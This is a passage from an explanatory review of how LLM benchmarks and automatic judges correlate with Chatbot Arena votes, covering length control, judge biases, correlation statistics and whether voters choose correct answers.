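With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed versions. A version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places in the ranking. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although in a statistical test the probability of so large a gain arising by chance was about 7%.

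The narrower range shows that the benchmark is harder to manipulate, which is an improvement regardless of Arena's votes. The higher correlation shows only that the benchmark now agrees more closely with Arena. The benchmark's designers at first did not correct for length because people also tend to favour longer answers. They later concluded that models could exploit the automatic judge's bias in ways that would probably not have worked on people. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and accept that its users may respond to surface features more than to factual accuracy.

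Nearly empty outputs designed to exploit the scoring have scored highly on such benchmarks. Length control could be exploited this way because an answer's losses could be attributed to its shortness. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, the win rate was 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. Limiting the size of *c* lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

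### Arena-Hard's two criteria

Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard from Arena's own prompts. They started with 200,000, removed duplicates, non-English prompts and conversations of more than one turn, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. They dropped prompts with fewer than six of the seven and topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five. They drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics, for a total of 500. An LLM judge writes its own answer to each prompt and then compares the tested model's answer with a baseline's, once in each order.

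"From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks: Arena-Hard and BenchBuilder Pipeline" proposed better ways to compare a benchmark with Arena, because a correlation between rankings ignores how certain each ranking is. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on the benchmark. Agreement with confidence is the average score over all model pairs. A pair scores 1 if Arena and the benchmark both separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if they separate them in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them.

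Four invented models show how this works.

| | Arena score (interval) | Benchmark score (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1250 (1244–1256) | 62% (59–65) |
| Model B | 1230 (1224–1236) | 48% (45–51) |
| Model C | 1226 (1220–1232) | 70% (67–73) |
| Model D | 1180 (1174–1186) | 46% (43–49) |

| Pair | Arena | Benchmark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A ahead | A ahead | 1 |
| A and C | A ahead | C ahead | −1 |
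| A and D | A ahead | A ahead | 1 |
| B and C | not separated | C ahead | 0 |
| B and D | B ahead | not separated | 0 |
| C and D | C ahead | C ahead | 1 |

The benchmark separates five of the six pairs, so its separability is 83%. Its points add up to 2, so its agreement with confidence is 2/6, or 33%.

Separability needs no outside standard, but it measures only precision. A benchmark that counted the words in each answer would separate most models. Agreement with confidence treats Arena as correct. Suppose model C gives more correct answers than model A, but in a style that voters dislike. The benchmark correctly ranks C above A and loses a point for it. If its intervals had been too wide to separate the two models, its agreement would have been higher, at 3/6, or 50%.

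Li and colleagues applied the criteria to 20 models.

| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Spearman correlation with Arena | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

MT-Bench has nearly as high a Spearman correlation as the others, yet it separated fewer than a quarter of the pairs, which is a strong argument for the new criteria. The agreement figures do not quite fit the published definition, though. Under that definition, a pair that the benchmark fails to separate scores zero, so agreement should never exceed separability, but it does for Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The researchers most likely averaged only over pairs that Arena separates. In the invented example, that would give an agreement of 2/5, or 40%.

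The paper's headline figure is a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and human preference. The researchers got this figure by adjusting both Arena-Hard and Arena for the length and formatting of answers, and by using only Arena's harder English prompts. The adjustment did make the benchmark more resistant to manipulation. Telling Llama-3.1-70B to answer in more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without the adjustment, but with the adjustment the detailed version scored slightly below the ordinary one.

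### MixEval and the voters who disagree with it

MixEval scores answers against a key. Ni and colleagues trained a model to find questions like those people ask in everyday life, and used it to collect about two million from a huge archive of web pages. They matched questions from this collection with the most similar ones in existing benchmarks, such as MMLU and the trivia test TriviaQA, which already had answers. This gave them a test of 4,000 questions whose mix of topics resembled that of questions people ask online.

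They also made a harder version with 1,000 questions. A question's difficulty score is the sum of the accuracies of the models that got it wrong. A question missed only by two models with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 1.7, but it would score 0.9 if their accuracies were 0.5 and 0.4. They favoured questions with high scores while keeping the mix of topics close to the original.

The benchmark scores models by the percentage of questions they answer correctly, yet the first advantage the paper lists is a 0.96 correlation with Arena. That figure is for the hard version, while the full version reached 0.93. Some models still scored quite differently on the benchmark than on Arena.

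| | MixEval | MixEval-Hard | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B | 84.1% | 48.3% | 1147 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.7% | 42.8% | 1178 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.7% | 43.0% | 1102 |

Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate, but their Arena scores imply that Haiku would win about 61% of votes between them. Qwen answered about 176 more of the 4,000 questions correctly than Haiku, a difference too large to attribute to chance, but their Arena scores imply that Haiku would win 54% of votes against Qwen.

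MixEval should lose credit for ranking Qwen above Haiku if its purpose is to predict votes. If its purpose is to measure how often a model is right, the disagreement is a reason to look for a fault, such as errors in the answer key or questions unlike the ones people ask. A reader who finds no fault should conclude that Qwen was more accurate on these questions and that voters preferred Haiku for other reasons, or on other kinds of prompt. The equal scores of Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo do not show that Arena's voters were mistaken to prefer Haiku, since it may have explained its answers better.

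The problem with using Arena as the only criterion is clearer in tests of a single skill. In the correlations Ni and colleagues collected, the programming benchmark MBPP correlated at only 0.28 with Arena but at 0.83 with HumanEval, another programming benchmark. Both benchmarks run the model's code to see whether it works. MBPP's correlation with HumanEval is better evidence of whether it measures programming than its correlation with Arena, which alone would make it look like a poor benchmark.

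Ni and colleagues also argued for their way of choosing questions on the grounds that their matched set correlated more strongly with Arena than a set with equal numbers from each source benchmark. If designers keep whichever questions make accuracy agree with votes, the remaining questions will tend to be those on which correctness and preference agree. The test still scores answers as right or wrong, but it becomes a weaker independent check on the voters.

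### Replacing the voters with models

In *Decentralized Arena*, Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 66 models judge one another, so that the ranking would not depend on one model's preferences. To place a new model, the other models first vote on whether its answers are better than those of the model in the middle of the existing ranking. If it wins, they next compare it with the model halfway up the top half, and so on until it has a rough position. Further comparisons with its neighbours then refine that position. Votes from higher-ranked models get more weight. The paper was published in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language technology.

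The method achieved a Spearman correlation of 0.974 with Arena. In one test, Llama-3-70B as the only judge achieved 0.815, compared with 0.956 for the full group, partly because Llama favoured its own answers and those of related models. Pooling many judges helps with biases like this, which differ from model to model, but does little about a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for confident answers.

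Yin and colleagues rank a few models on each candidate question and keep the questions whose rankings are closest to the average ranking across all the questions. This removes badly written questions, but it could also remove a good question with an attractive wrong answer if most of the judges prefer that answer and the resulting ranking is far from the average.

A benchmark's correlation with Arena shows little about what the benchmark measures. In one comparison of three benchmarks, MixEval, which has an answer key, came second at 0.965, ahead of AlpacaEval, which relies on an LLM judge, at 0.935. Nobody could tell from the correlations alone which of the three checks whether answers are correct.

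Arena has since automated its own voting. Its AutoEval system, introduced in July 2026, uses a reward model, which is a model trained on human choices to predict which answer people will prefer. Arena trained it on millions of votes from the site. AutoEval scores a new model in four steps:

1. It samples real prompts, with their answers, from the live site.
2. The new model answers each prompt, and its answer replaces one of the original two.
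3. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a fractional vote. Scores of 2.0 and 1.2, for example, give the first answer 69% of a vote.
4. AutoEval combines these votes with people's votes on other models and calculates an Arena score in the usual way.

This takes less than an hour. Arena labels the score as automatic and updates it once enough people have voted.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score every model released after that date. The automatic ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from people's votes. AutoEval also picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores differed by over 10 points, and every time when they differed by over 15. This is high precision, because a model with a 10-point lead wins only 51.4% of votes.

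### What the correlations support

AutoEval's test is good evidence that the system predicts votes, even on models absent from its training data. It may need regular retraining, since Arena warns that users' preferences change. The test is not evidence about correctness. If users keep choosing the wrong answer of $44 for the jacket's price, a reward model trained on their votes will tend to score such answers higher too, and its correlation with Arena will stay high.

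Defending Arena on the grounds that AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and Decentralized Arena produce similar rankings also risks circular reasoning, because their designers used agreement with Arena to decide what a good benchmark was. Dubois and colleagues compared three ways of correcting for length partly by their correlation with Arena, and Yin and colleagues compared ways of choosing questions by the same measure. Benchmarks developed this way were likely to agree with Arena whether or not its voters were right, so their agreement adds little support for it.

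### Close competitors and repeated runs

How well a benchmark predicts Arena's ranking depends heavily on how the benchmark works. Gao and colleagues varied the prompts, the judge, the form of its verdicts and the method of combining them, using 18 models and 12 judges. With AlpacaEval's prompts and GPT-4o as judge, the correlation with Arena was 0.88 when the judge picked a winner, but 0.66 when it rated how much better one answer was on a five-point scale. Switching to Arena-Hard's prompts raised these figures to 0.94 and 0.92. As with BLEU, a correlation found in one setting may not hold in another.

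The same study found that benchmarks were much worse at ordering models of similar strength. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. With AlpacaEval's prompts and GPT-4o as judge, tau fell by about 0.25 when they counted only pairs within roughly 40 Arena points of each other, so about one more pair in eight was in the wrong order. Noise in Arena's ranking cannot fully explain the drop, because the researchers left out pairs whose Arena confidence intervals overlapped. The drop matters to developers because they mostly compare models of similar strength.

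In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) tested how stable the results are by having GPT-4.1 judge the same pairs of answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts three times, with identical instructions. On average, 21.2% of the outcomes changed between a win, a loss and a tie, but the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so the total score moved by only about one point out of 100. That still moved the tested model from 11th to 7th and back to 11th out of 28, because several others had nearly the same score.

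Yorke then told the judge to put factual and technical accuracy first. The outcome changed on 26.9% of prompts, somewhat more than repetition alone would explain, but the total score fell by only half a point. Two judges with different priorities can therefore disagree about many of a model's answers and still give it almost the same score and agree equally well with Arena.

### Judges and human disagreement

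Researchers also defend automatic judges by showing that they agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, as Zheng and colleagues did for GPT-4. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, found that this comparison can make a judge look better than it is when people often disagree. If two people choose different answers, their agreement is zero, but a judge choosing between their answers by coin flip must agree with one of them. Such cases make even a random judge look as good as a person.

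Elangovan and colleagues therefore separated the cases on which people agreed from those on which they did not. They used sentence pairs for which five people had decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Overall, an LLM judge matched the majority about as well as people matched one another, with chance-corrected scores of 0.72 and 0.70. On the 58% of pairs where all five people agreed, the judge scored 0.83, compared with 1.00 by definition for the people. The judge's mistakes on these pairs matter most because the right answer should be clearest there.

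In a small sample of 36 MT-Bench comparisons between Claude and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the majority of voters preferred Claude 39% of the time, and so did GPT-4 as judge. GPT-4 matched the majority on only 69% of the individual comparisons, and on 8 of the 14 where the voters were unanimous, but its errors happened to cancel out, so win rates alone would have shown perfect agreement. It did much better on unanimous cases in other pairings, matching the voters on 10 of 11 when GPT-3.5 Turbo faced GPT-4.

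A judge can also agree with people on single votes because both respond to presentation. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that used only the surface form of answers, and it reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge can therefore match a good share of votes without checking whether the answers are true.

### SOS-Bench and measured knowledge

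In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared eight leading models' results on two preference benchmarks, Arena and Arena-Hard, with their results on two collections of tests that have answer keys, HELM and LiveBench.

| Pair of evaluations | Correlation |
|---|---|
| HELM and LiveBench | 0.94 |
| Arena and Arena-Hard | 0.81 |
| Arena and HELM | 0.68 |
| Arena and LiveBench | 0.65 |
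| Arena-Hard and LiveBench | 0.51 |
| Arena-Hard and HELM | 0.40 |

Arena-Hard agreed with the answer keys less well than Arena did. This can happen because a benchmark that correlates with Arena does not necessarily correlate with a test of correctness as well as Arena does. If a benchmark has a correlation of 0.98 with Arena, and Arena has a correlation of 0.65 with the test, the benchmark's correlation with the test could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.79. If the benchmark's correlation with Arena is 0.81 instead, the range widens to between 0.08 and 0.97.

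The weak correlations come from only eight leading models, which differ less than a mixed group does. Yin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.925 between LiveBench and Arena using up to 66 models. The weak correlations therefore show only that preference and correctness can rank the models people most want to compare differently, not that the two are unrelated in general.

Feuer and colleagues also tested directly what an Arena-Hard judge penalises. They took one high-scoring model's answers, altered them all in one respect, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

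| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge's instructions listed correctness as a criterion, yet the judge penalized a false statement in every answer far less than an irritating tone. Some leniency is defensible, because a long answer with one error may still be useful. But the judge also penalized brevity almost five times as heavily as falsehood, which is harder to defend, especially since the researchers had the answers shortened without removing any factual claims.

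To see whether higher scores went with better models, the researchers assembled SOS-Bench from 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, with more than 150,000 questions. They tested small models on it before and after preference training. One model's Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8 after the training. On SOS-Bench, its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9, and its world knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Its instruction following score rose from 36.6 to 38.5, a change within the margin of error. Two other models also gained on Arena-Hard and lost one or two points on knowledge.

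The study used one judge-based benchmark, one set of preference data and models with about eight billion parameters, and it warns against assuming that all such benchmarks behave the same way. The losses of knowledge were also small, and a developer might accept them in return for a safer model. But the developer would need to know about the losses to make that choice, and the Arena-Hard scores did not show them.

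## Whether preferred models also score higher on tests

If people preferred the models that answer more questions correctly, votes and test scores could substitute for each other. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) looked for such a link in Meta's four Llama 2 Chat models. These have 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained them in much the same way.

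The researchers paid 2,104 people to compare the Llama models' conversations with those of GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale, from strongly preferring Llama to strongly preferring GPT-3.5. At least three people rated each of 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. The prompts covered areas such as factual questions, code, writing and safety, many of them divided into narrower topics. One prompt asked for the tallest mountain in the world, another for a minestrone recipe, and another for a friendlier way to tell somebody to stop parking in the writer's space. The researchers averaged the ratings by topic, which gave each model 55 human scores.

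Each model also had 160 test scores, including one for each MMLU subject. Most came from answer keys or from running the model's code, though a few measured word overlap with a reference text. The researchers relied mainly on the Pearson correlation, written *r*. Unlike the Spearman correlation, which uses ranks, it uses the scores themselves, so it reaches 1 or −1 only when one score plotted against the other forms a straight line.

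Most human ratings rose with most test scores. The tests that tracked the ratings best included HellaSwag, TriviaQA and the MMLU questions on nutrition and sociology. A test of whether a model follows instructions that go against its usual behaviour, which users want, also had one of the highest correlations. University science problems and several tests of common sense had little relation to the ratings.

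Human ratings for help with language and for open questions were unrelated to scores on most tests. The result for open questions surprised Schaeffer and colleagues because some of the tests consist of such questions. Models with higher test scores tended to get lower ratings for safety and for conversations in which people tried to draw out dishonest or harmful replies. The researchers suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety tests may be poor.

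### What four models can establish

With only four models, high correlations often arise by chance. If two unrelated measures each follow a bell curve, their correlation across four models is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. About one unrelated pair in ten will therefore have a correlation above 0.8, so among 160 unrelated tests, about 16 would correlate that strongly with any given human score. Chance alone would have produced the result that Schaeffer and colleagues found promising, that every human score correlated, positively or negatively, with at least some tests.

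Model size explains the positive correlations better than luck, which is unlikely to produce so many. The four models differ mainly in size, and larger models do better at most things, so any two skills that improve with size will correlate across the four. For example, a larger model may write better minestrone recipes and know more about sociology without either skill depending on the other.

The researchers also found that three underlying dimensions accounted for the full table of correlations, which they interpret as a general ability plus subtler factors such as safety. But Pearson correlations across four models can never have more than three dimensions, because the four scores' distances from their average sum to zero, so any three determine the fourth. The number of dimensions therefore reflects the sample size and is not evidence about language models.

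To test whether test scores could predict human ratings, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a linear formula to three of the four models and used it to predict the fourth model's human scores, repeating this for each model. Most predictions were close. But the formula used about 150 test scores and was fitted to only three models, so countless different formulas would have fitted those three perfectly. In two of the four rounds, the omitted model was also between two others in size, so its human scores could be reasonably guessed without any test scores. The researchers warn against reading too much into the result.

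Predicting the ratings of a model from another company would be a harder test, because its knowledge and conversational style might not improve together. In the MT-Bench study, for example, LLaMA-13B scored higher on knowledge than a smaller Vicuna model but was much worse at conversation.

### Correlation through a common ability

Two measures can correlate strongly without measuring the same thing. Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase with age, but the correlation should nearly vanish among children born in the same month.

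A simple model applies this to votes and tests. Suppose each language model has some general ability, and that

preference score = ability + *e*₁

test score = ability + *e*₂

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent of each other and of ability, and each has a standard deviation of 1. Here *e*₁ is everything that affects votes apart from ability, such as charm or formatting, and *e*₂ is everything else that affects the test, such as practice with multiple-choice questions. Statisticians would call both terms noise, but collecting more votes would not remove a model's charm.

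If ability has a standard deviation of *s* across the models, its variance is *s*². The two scores have only ability in common, so their covariance is also *s*². Each score has a total variance of *s*² + 1, which gives

*r* = *s*² / (*s*² + 1).

In a mixed group of models, old and new, large and small, *s* might be 3, which gives a correlation of 9/10, or 0.9. Among the leading models, *s* might be only 0.5, which gives 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The correlation drops only because the choice of models has changed, since the votes and the test work exactly as before.

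If all these quantities are normally distributed, we can also work out what the preferred of two randomly chosen models is likely to be good at.

| | Mixed group (*s* = 3) | Leading models (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between preference and test | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Preferred model also has the higher test score | 86% | 56% |
| Preferred model has more ability | 90% | 65% |

A buyer choosing between two leading models therefore learns little about their test scores from the votes, even if the published correlation is 0.9. Using both measures helps somewhat, because a model that is ahead on both has more ability in 76% of cases. If each model is ahead on one measure, and the buyer knows only which is ahead on each, either is equally likely to have more ability. The choice then depends on whether the job needs what the test measures or what voters like.

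The assumption that *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent may be wrong. If developers gain votes through changes that reduce accuracy, the correlation among leading models could be lower than 0.2, or even negative.

Tests with answer keys also seem to measure a common ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the rankings from 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks from the same category correlated at 0.79 and those from different categories at 0.68, so a coding test predicts results in another subject almost as well as on another coding test. Epoch AI warns that these correlations are higher when a benchmark's models come from many different years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task, which is the effect of a large *s*.

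Given the median of 0.73, votes that correlate with a test at about 0.7 agree with it roughly as well as another test would.

### Satisfaction with voice assistants

*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) compared the test scores of audio models, which take spoken input, with people's experience of a whole conversation. English speakers in the United States held 776 ten-minute voice conversations, each with one of seven models. A fifth of the conversations were open chat, two-fifths were discussions with a set goal, and two-fifths were practical tasks such as booking a flight or managing a calendar. After each conversation, people rated that one model rather than choosing between two. They rated their overall satisfaction from 1 to 6, and also rated how well the assistant had understood them, how natural it was, how good its answers were, and how well it had helped them reach their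 goal.

The researchers also tested the models on about 16,000 items from 40 tasks, including speech recognition and following instructions, and averaged the results into a benchmark score between 0 and 1.

| Model | Satisfaction (1–6) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 4.98 | 0.575 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.66 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4o mini, with separate speech software | 4.51 | 0.498 |
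| Qwen3-Omni | 4.21 | 0.575 |
| Voxtral Small | 3.98 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 3.69 | 0.466 |
| Ultravox | 3.34 | 0.384 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.85. Much of it comes from Ultravox, the weakest model, without which the correlation is 0.72. Among the four best-rated models it is only 0.18, close to the 0.2 in the invented example, but four models is a small sample, as it was in the Llama study. GPT-4o audio and Qwen3-Omni have the same benchmark score, but their satisfaction ratings differ by more than three-quarters of a point, far more than chance would explain with over a hundred conversations each.

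Dissatisfied users' comments suggest what the benchmark missed. They complained most often about robotic speech (43%), stilted conversation (19%) and long-windedness (17%), while only 9% mentioned poor speech recognition. For Qwen3-Omni, the share complaining of long-windedness was 27%. In the ratings, however, overall satisfaction correlated more closely with task success (0.78) and answer quality (0.77) than with naturalness (0.63).

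Running the full benchmark on 18 models had taken about 1,520 hours of processor time and $2,400 in fees, so Gan and colleagues also compared ten ways of choosing a smaller set of items. The best method for sets of 50 or more grouped items by their meaning, their sound, the models' scores on them, and whether they needed audio. It then kept the most typical item from each group and weighted it by the group's size. On models that weren't used to choose the items, scores from fifty items chosen this way correlated at 0.93 with full benchmark scores, compared with 0.86 for fifty random items. A set of 200 matched the full benchmark's correlation of 0.85 with satisfaction.

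Gan and colleagues then changed the weights to predict satisfaction directly, by fitting a formula to the models' satisfaction ratings and their results on each item. The correlation rose to 0.978 with 100 items, compared with 0.949 when they fitted the same kind of formula to the full benchmark. The 0.978 is not comparable with 0.85, because they fitted the formula to six models at a time but calculated the correlation over all seven, so six of the seven predictions were for models whose ratings the formula had already used. They acknowledge that this inflates the figures. In a separate check on only the left-out models, reweighted sets of more than ten items still predicted satisfaction better than the unweighted scores.

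The published benchmark reports two results separately, one that approximates the full test and one that predicts satisfaction. This lets a developer see when a new version has become more pleasant to talk to without becoming more accurate.

### Arena and test indices in 2026

Several studies from 2026 allow a similar comparison for text models. The largest comparison is in *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of which models academic papers test. *Frontier Lag* compared Arena scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single scale, for 53 models that had both in April 2026. The correlation was 0.934 (95% confidence interval 0.889 to 0.962).

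Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found a weaker link between human preference and test scores across 20 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. An index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines results from several benchmarks, correlated at 0.75 with Arena scores and at 0.97 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The second correlation may be high partly because GPQA Diamond was one of the seven tests in an earlier version of the index.

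The French government's voting site, Compar:IA, works much like Arena. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) uses about 127,000 of its votes to rank 116 models and compares the ranking with several tests.

| Votes from | Compared with | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Epoch Capabilities Index | 53 | 0.93 |
| Arena | Artificial Analysis index | 20 | 0.75 |
| Compar:IA | GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 |
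| Compar:IA | Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 |
| Compar:IA | LiveBench | 17 | 0.42 |

Models that people prefer tend to score higher on tests, but the strength of the correlation varies between studies. Wang and colleagues found a weaker correlation even though their models differed widely in ability, so the range of ability alone can't explain the difference. Sample size explains some of it, because a correlation of 0.75 across 20 models has a confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.90.

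Even at the highest correlation, 0.934, votes and tests would order about one pair of models in eight differently, according to the calculation used for the common-ability model. Most of those pairs will be close competitors. The earlier comparisons of Arena with LiveBench fit this pattern, since the correlation was much weaker among eight leading models than across a larger group.

### Two readings of a disagreement

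When a model does better in votes than on tests, the tests may not measure something users need, or users may have overlooked errors that lower its test scores. The audio study supports the first explanation, since a long-winded assistant will score too high on a benchmark that doesn't measure long-windedness.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, had a language model grade the accuracy of both answers in about 128,000 Arena comparisons on a scale from 0 to 10. They then estimated how accuracy, length and formatting affected the votes. Accuracy mattered most, but mainly when an answer was badly wrong. With everything else equal, a typical user would choose an answer graded 7 over one graded 3 in 73% of cases, but would choose a perfect answer over one graded 7 in only 57%. The user would choose an answer that was one standard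 deviation longer slightly more often than that, in 60% of cases.

Users may have overlooked the smaller errors, or noticed them and not minded. The grades may also be wrong. When the researchers sorted the grades into low, medium and high, a second language model agreed with about 81% of them.

Even perfectly attentive voters might disagree with a test. In the same data, average accuracy on Arena users' own prompts correlated at only 0.66 with an index of benchmark scores across 106 models. Even if people had voted only for accuracy, their ranking could have differed noticeably from the index, because their questions differ from those in the tests. Users also have different tastes. The average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, but Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of users prefer one without.

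Adjusting for style does not show which explanation is right. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted voters' rankings for formatting, the correlation with the Epoch index fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and the correlations with the six other tests they used also fell slightly. These changes were too small to distinguish from chance. If formatting only distracted voters, the adjustment should have brought their ranking closer to the test results. But better models may also format their answers more clearly, in which case the adjustment removes a real merit along with the distraction.

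The researchers conclude that only an experiment can separate the effect of an answer's presentation from that of its content, by changing the presentation while keeping the content fixed. A second experiment could point out the errors in an answer and let people vote again. If they switched to the correct answer, it would mean they had missed errors they cared about. If they kept their original choice, it would mean the test was penalising errors that did not matter to them.

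A third kind of evidence is an outcome that neither the votes nor the tests measure. For example, *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* scored 17 models on teamwork in a 2026 comparison. The scores correlated at 0.92 with the Artificial Analysis index and at 0.76 with Arena. Gemini 4 Argon scored 11 points higher on teamwork than Claude Fable 5.1, although the two were within a point of each other on the index.

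*GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of strategy games, similarly compared how well its own ranking and Arena's predicted ten models' results in three games that the benchmark had not included. The researchers decided on their analysis before looking up any Arena scores. The benchmark's ranking correlated with the results at 0.99, and Arena's at 0.68.

Both studies measured outcomes that were closer to a test than to ordinary conversation, which may have favoured the tests. To learn what chat users need, researchers would have to follow up with them after they vote and record whether the code ran, the recipe worked, or the shopper paid the expected price.

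## Whether people vote for the correct answer

Many mathematics questions have a single right answer, so votes on them show how often people choose a correct response over a wrong one. Jung and colleagues examined such votes in their collection of 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models from April to July 2025.

The researchers started with 8,035 prompts that the dataset labels as mathematics. GPT-5.2 selected the 2,773 that had a definite, checkable answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then separately judged whether each response was correct, and the researchers kept the 2,143 cases in which the two graders agreed. They report percentages, so any counts derived from them are approximate.

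| Graders' verdict | Share of cases | Cases | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response correct | 23% | 493 | 74% chose the correct one (about 365) |
| Both correct | 67% | 1,436 | 56% named a winner (about 804) |
| Both wrong | 10% | 214 | Not reported |

Voters can show a preference for correctness only when exactly one of the two responses is correct, which was true in roughly 490 cases. In about 800 others, voters picked a winner between two correct responses. Correctness and preference were still positively correlated (Spearman 0.71), so voters do not ignore correctness.

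Even so, a small advantage in presentation can cancel a large one in accuracy. Suppose model A solves 90% of problems and model B solves 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only A is right on 18% of the problems, and only B is right on 8%. If voters choose the correct response in 74% of those cases and never declare a tie, A gets 15.4% of all votes from them and B gets 10.6%. On the remaining problems, both models are right or both are wrong, and B would tie overall by winning 53% of the votes there.

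### Ties and model graders

Jung and colleagues do not say whether the total behind their 74% figure includes ties, so it is unclear how many of the other 26% of votes went to wrong answers. The total behind their 56% figure for pairs of correct responses does include ties. If the same is true of the 74%, and ties made up 15% of the votes, only 11% went to the wrong response, and the correct response would have won 87% of the votes that named a winner. At least some of the 26% went to wrong answers, since the researchers found users who had picked them.

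In a small test reported in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared 96 pairs of answers and judged the two answers equally good in 39. In the other 57, their choice matched a language model's correctness grades 41 times. That is 72% of the votes that named a winner, but only 43% of all votes.

Ties also lower the baseline against which the 74% should be compared. Without ties, voters who ignored correctness would choose the correct response half the time. If they declared ties as often as actual voters did when both responses were correct, they would choose it 28% of the time.

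The use of model graders, which had no answer key, adds further uncertainty. Each grader saw the question and both responses together, and had to give a reason for calling each response correct or incorrect. Requiring two graders to agree should remove many mistakes, but it also removed 630 cases, 23% of the questions with definite answers. Those questions were probably harder or less clear than the rest, and voters may have done worse on them.

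Any remaining grading errors could make the 74% too low or too high. If a tenth of the 493 cases really had two correct responses, and voters split evenly between them, then voters chose correctly in about 77% of the cases with only one correct response. But both graders may also have accepted a plausible wrong answer that voters accepted too. Such a case would count as having two correct responses, so the voter's mistake would be left out of the figures.

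The 2,143 cases are also only 1.6% of the votes in the collection. Voters can redo a sum but may have no quick way to check a claim about history or law, so their accuracy on mathematics is a poor guide to their accuracy on other subjects.

### Choosing between two correct answers

Jung and colleagues wanted to find out what decides a vote when both responses are right, so they had GPT-5.2 look for recurring stylistic features in samples of the responses. It listed six: conciseness, elaboration, rich structure, step-by-step derivation, careful handling of assumptions, and engagement with the user. It then recorded which of these each response had.

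Jung and colleagues measured the overlap between two responses with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. For example, a concise, well-structured response and an elaborate, well-structured one share one feature out of three, so their similarity is 0.33. When voters picked a winner between two correct responses, the average similarity was 0.3, compared with 0.5 for responses paired at random. The researchers take this as a sign that the winner stood out in style.

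The comparison may exaggerate the difference. GPT-5.2 looked at the two responses to a question side by side and assigned each feature to one, both or neither. A grader asked to compare two texts tends to find contrasts, and GPT-5.2 had never compared the randomly paired responses with each other. Pairs that voters called a tie would have been a better comparison than random pairs.

Of the winning responses, 50% were concise, 48% were elaborate and 39% had a rich structure. Jung and colleagues do not report these shares for the losing responses, so the numbers don't show which features win votes. Winners were concise about as often as they were elaborate, which suggests that no single length suits every voter or every problem. Statistical adjustment for style can remove an average preference for longer answers, but a vote between two correct answers still isn't evidence about correctness.

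Such votes may still reflect real differences in quality. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), annotators compared mathematical proofs by language models on five dimensions, including conciseness. Two annotators independently reached the same decisive verdict on a substantial fraction of the pairs. Annotators also regularly preferred one proof on some dimensions and the other proof on the rest, so they were not relying only on a general impression. An Arena voter must combine such judgements into a single choice.

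Rankings by topic can reveal accuracy that the overall ranking hides. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese open model, ranked 19th overall in the Arena data but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. It won 95% of its votes on algebra problems and 92% on advanced number theory. Its accuracy ranked fourth, and Jung and colleagues suggest that it also gained from combining concise answers with clear structure and derivations.

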